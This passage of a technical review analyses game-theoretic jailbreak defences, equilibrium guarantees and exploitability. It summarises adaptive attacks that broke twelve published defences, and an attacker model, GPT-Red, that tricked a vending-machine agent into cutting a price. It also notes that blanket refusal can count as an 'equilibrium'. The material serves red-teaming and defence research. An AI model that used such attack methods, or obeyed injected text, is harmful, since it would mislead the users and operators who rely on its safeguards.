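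Paulus and colleagues claim that their game has a unique equilibrium. Their argument includes a penalty for moving away from the original model and assumes that the defender can set its reply probabilities separately for every possible prompt, which a neural network can't do. They also write the optimal reply as a function of the original request and whether it is harmful, even though the defender sees only the disguised prompt. This step works if the prompt reveals that information, but it fails for the dual-use requests that Sun and colleagues studied, where an attacker and an honest user send the same text.

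At this equilibrium, the model still has some probability of giving a harmful reply. With the penalty, the probability of each reply is its probability under the original model multiplied by e^(R/β), up to a constant, where R is the reply's reward and β is 0.1. If a safe reply earns 1 more than a harmful one, the odds of the harmful reply relative to the safe one fall by a factor of about 22,000.

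Guard classifiers can be trained in the same way. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired a guard with a generator that writes difficult examples in several languages. This produced a single guard that beat the previous best by nearly 10% on English benchmarks and ran 4.5 times as fast. They prove convergence to an equilibrium of the game between generator and guard. That equilibrium covers only the examples the generator can produce, which may not include the attacks a jailbreaker would write. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

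*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* describes a defence called the "Purple Agent", which blocks prompts close to known or predicted jailbreaks without retraining the model. In tests, it reduced the number of jailbreaks from 79 to 39 over 200 queries to DeepSeek-V3, but only from 34 to 27 over 100 queries to Llama 3.1 70B.

The paper calls a conversation a local equilibrium if nearby prompts have a low average chance of success, but an attacker would use the best nearby prompt. If one variation in a hundred always works and the rest fail, the average is 1%, yet the attacker can succeed every time by using that variation. The payoff also depends only on jailbreaks, so blocking every prompt would be an equilibrium, as in La Malfa and colleagues' game.

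### What a defender at equilibrium guarantees

In the talk, Jaques said that a defender at equilibrium can respond safely to any prompt. In the short proof, a judge scores each exchange from −1 to 1, the defender tries to raise the score, and a refusal scores 0.

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so its expected score at equilibrium is at least 0.
2. At equilibrium, the attacker can't lower the score by switching to any other prompt.
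3. Every prompt therefore gets a score of at least 0, which counts as safe.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees less than it seems to, because refusing everything also gives every prompt a score of at least 0. Blanket refusal is itself an equilibrium if at least one request has no reply that scores better than a refusal. The attacker sends that request, the defender refuses, and neither can gain by changing. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but Liu and colleagues avoid it in practice by including harmless requests and penalising refusals of them.

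The score is also an average when the model draws its replies at random. Suppose a useful, safe reply to some prompt scores 1 and a harmful one scores −1. A model that gives the harmful reply 40% of the time has an expected score of 0.2, which satisfies the theorem. An attacker who sends the prompt ten times gets at least one harmful reply with probability 99.4%. The theorem rules out harmful replies only for prompts where no safe reply scores above 0.

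An equilibrium limits the payoff to the value of the game, which can be high. For example, the value is 0.9 when the defender has only F1 and F2 against A3. In the threshold game, even the optimal mixture sometimes answers the most severe requests.

Step 2 also requires an exact equilibrium over all prompts, including those the attacker never tried in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to reach in practice. Suppose the game's value is 0 and the defender is only close to equilibrium, so the attacker can lower the score to −0.05 at worst. The model might then comply 5% of the time with a prompt where refusal is the best reply, and an attacker who tried that prompt 45 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

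### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The exploitability of a defence D is the amount by which its worst-case payoff exceeds the value of the game, V:

exploitability(D) = max over attacks A of payoff(A, D) − V.

An optimal mixture has an exploitability of 0. In the two-filter game, using each filter half the time concedes 0.45 to A2, so that mixture has an exploitability of 0.05. A model with a very low average rate of harmful replies can still be highly exploitable, because an attacker needs only one prompt that reliably works.

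The attacker's maximum payoff is taken over every possible attack, so testing only the attacks that someone found gives a lower bound on it. If the best attack found succeeds 10% of the time, the best response succeeds at least that often and could succeed 90% of the time. A search can therefore show that a defence is weak, but a failed search can't show that it is strong. An upper bound requires a certificate, and it holds only for the attacks the certificate covers.

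The value V is usually unknown as well, but researchers can measure distance from equilibrium without it. They take the attacker's payoff when it plays its best response to the defender's current strategy, and subtract its payoff when the defender plays the best response to the attacker's current strategy. This gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. An imperfect search for best responses underestimates the first payoff and overestimates the second, so both errors make the players look closer to equilibrium than they are.

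Slowing progress is even weaker evidence. *CHASE* (2026) reports that the defender improved by 23 percentage points in one round and 10 in the next, and interprets the slowdown as a sign of convergence. An attacker that had stopped finding new attacks would produce the same pattern. Over three rounds, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76%, although its successful prompts became much less convincing.

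Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) provide a better check for cycling in *GPT-Red*, which describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. They ran attackers from different points in a training run against defenders from different points. If the players had been cycling, later attackers should have lost their ability to beat some earlier defenders. Instead, later attackers did better against nearly all of them. This suggests that the attacker made real progress, but it doesn't measure how far either side was from an equilibrium.

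### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Weak tests can make a defence look safer than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past all twelve.

They used four kinds of attack, which all propose prompts, score the results and use the scores to propose better ones:

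- Gradient attacks compute which changes to the text should help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success.
- Search keeps the most promising prompts and has a language model write variations on them.
- People try to break the defence by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

Nasr and colleagues chose whichever automated attack they expected to work best against each defence. They checked the successes by hand in case the attacks had only fooled the automated judge.

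| Defence | Approach | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
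| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter with a separate detector | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test | bypassed every time |
| MELON | Compares the normal run with a hidden second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Before the attackers adapted, a benchmark's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

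Data Sentinel and MELON are the defences most relevant to randomising because they rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel was trained with a minimax objective to prepare it for adaptive attacks, but an attack that redefined the task, instead of openly overriding it, still got past the detector. Against MELON, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the hidden run, only about 19 percentage points less than when it knew.

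Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker in their tests. They assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When attacking detectors, the search could also use the detector's confidence score, which a company could hide. Attackers faced no penalty for failed attempts, so the results don't measure what monitoring and bans would add. The success rates are not directly comparable between defences because the benchmarks differed.

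Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing defences with fixed lists of old attacks, or with standard automated attacks that have small budgets and aren't adapted to the defence. AdvGame's results come from tests of these kinds. Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG directly against the trained model, but with default settings, so the 7–25% in the table above is a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. However, Nasr and colleagues also note that for images, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it optimised attacks during training, as AdvGame and GPT-Red both do.

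GPT-Red was a much stronger test. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train it as for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. Early versions tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks when they faced only one defender, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. The finished attacker found more successful prompt injections than human experts had in a public competition. It also tricked an AI system that ran a real vending machine into cutting the price of an item to 50 cents.

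OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a single model that OpenAI does not claim is at an equilibrium. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, with repeated access to it, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for that competition, although those attacks were a fixed list. On attacks and scenarios held out of its training, the share of attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

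These results are better than those of the twelve earlier defences, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, the same attacker that tested it. A different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. The results also mainly concern prompt injection, since GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks.

Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers have held up well against human jailbreakers, but this record also gives only a lower limit on what attackers could find.
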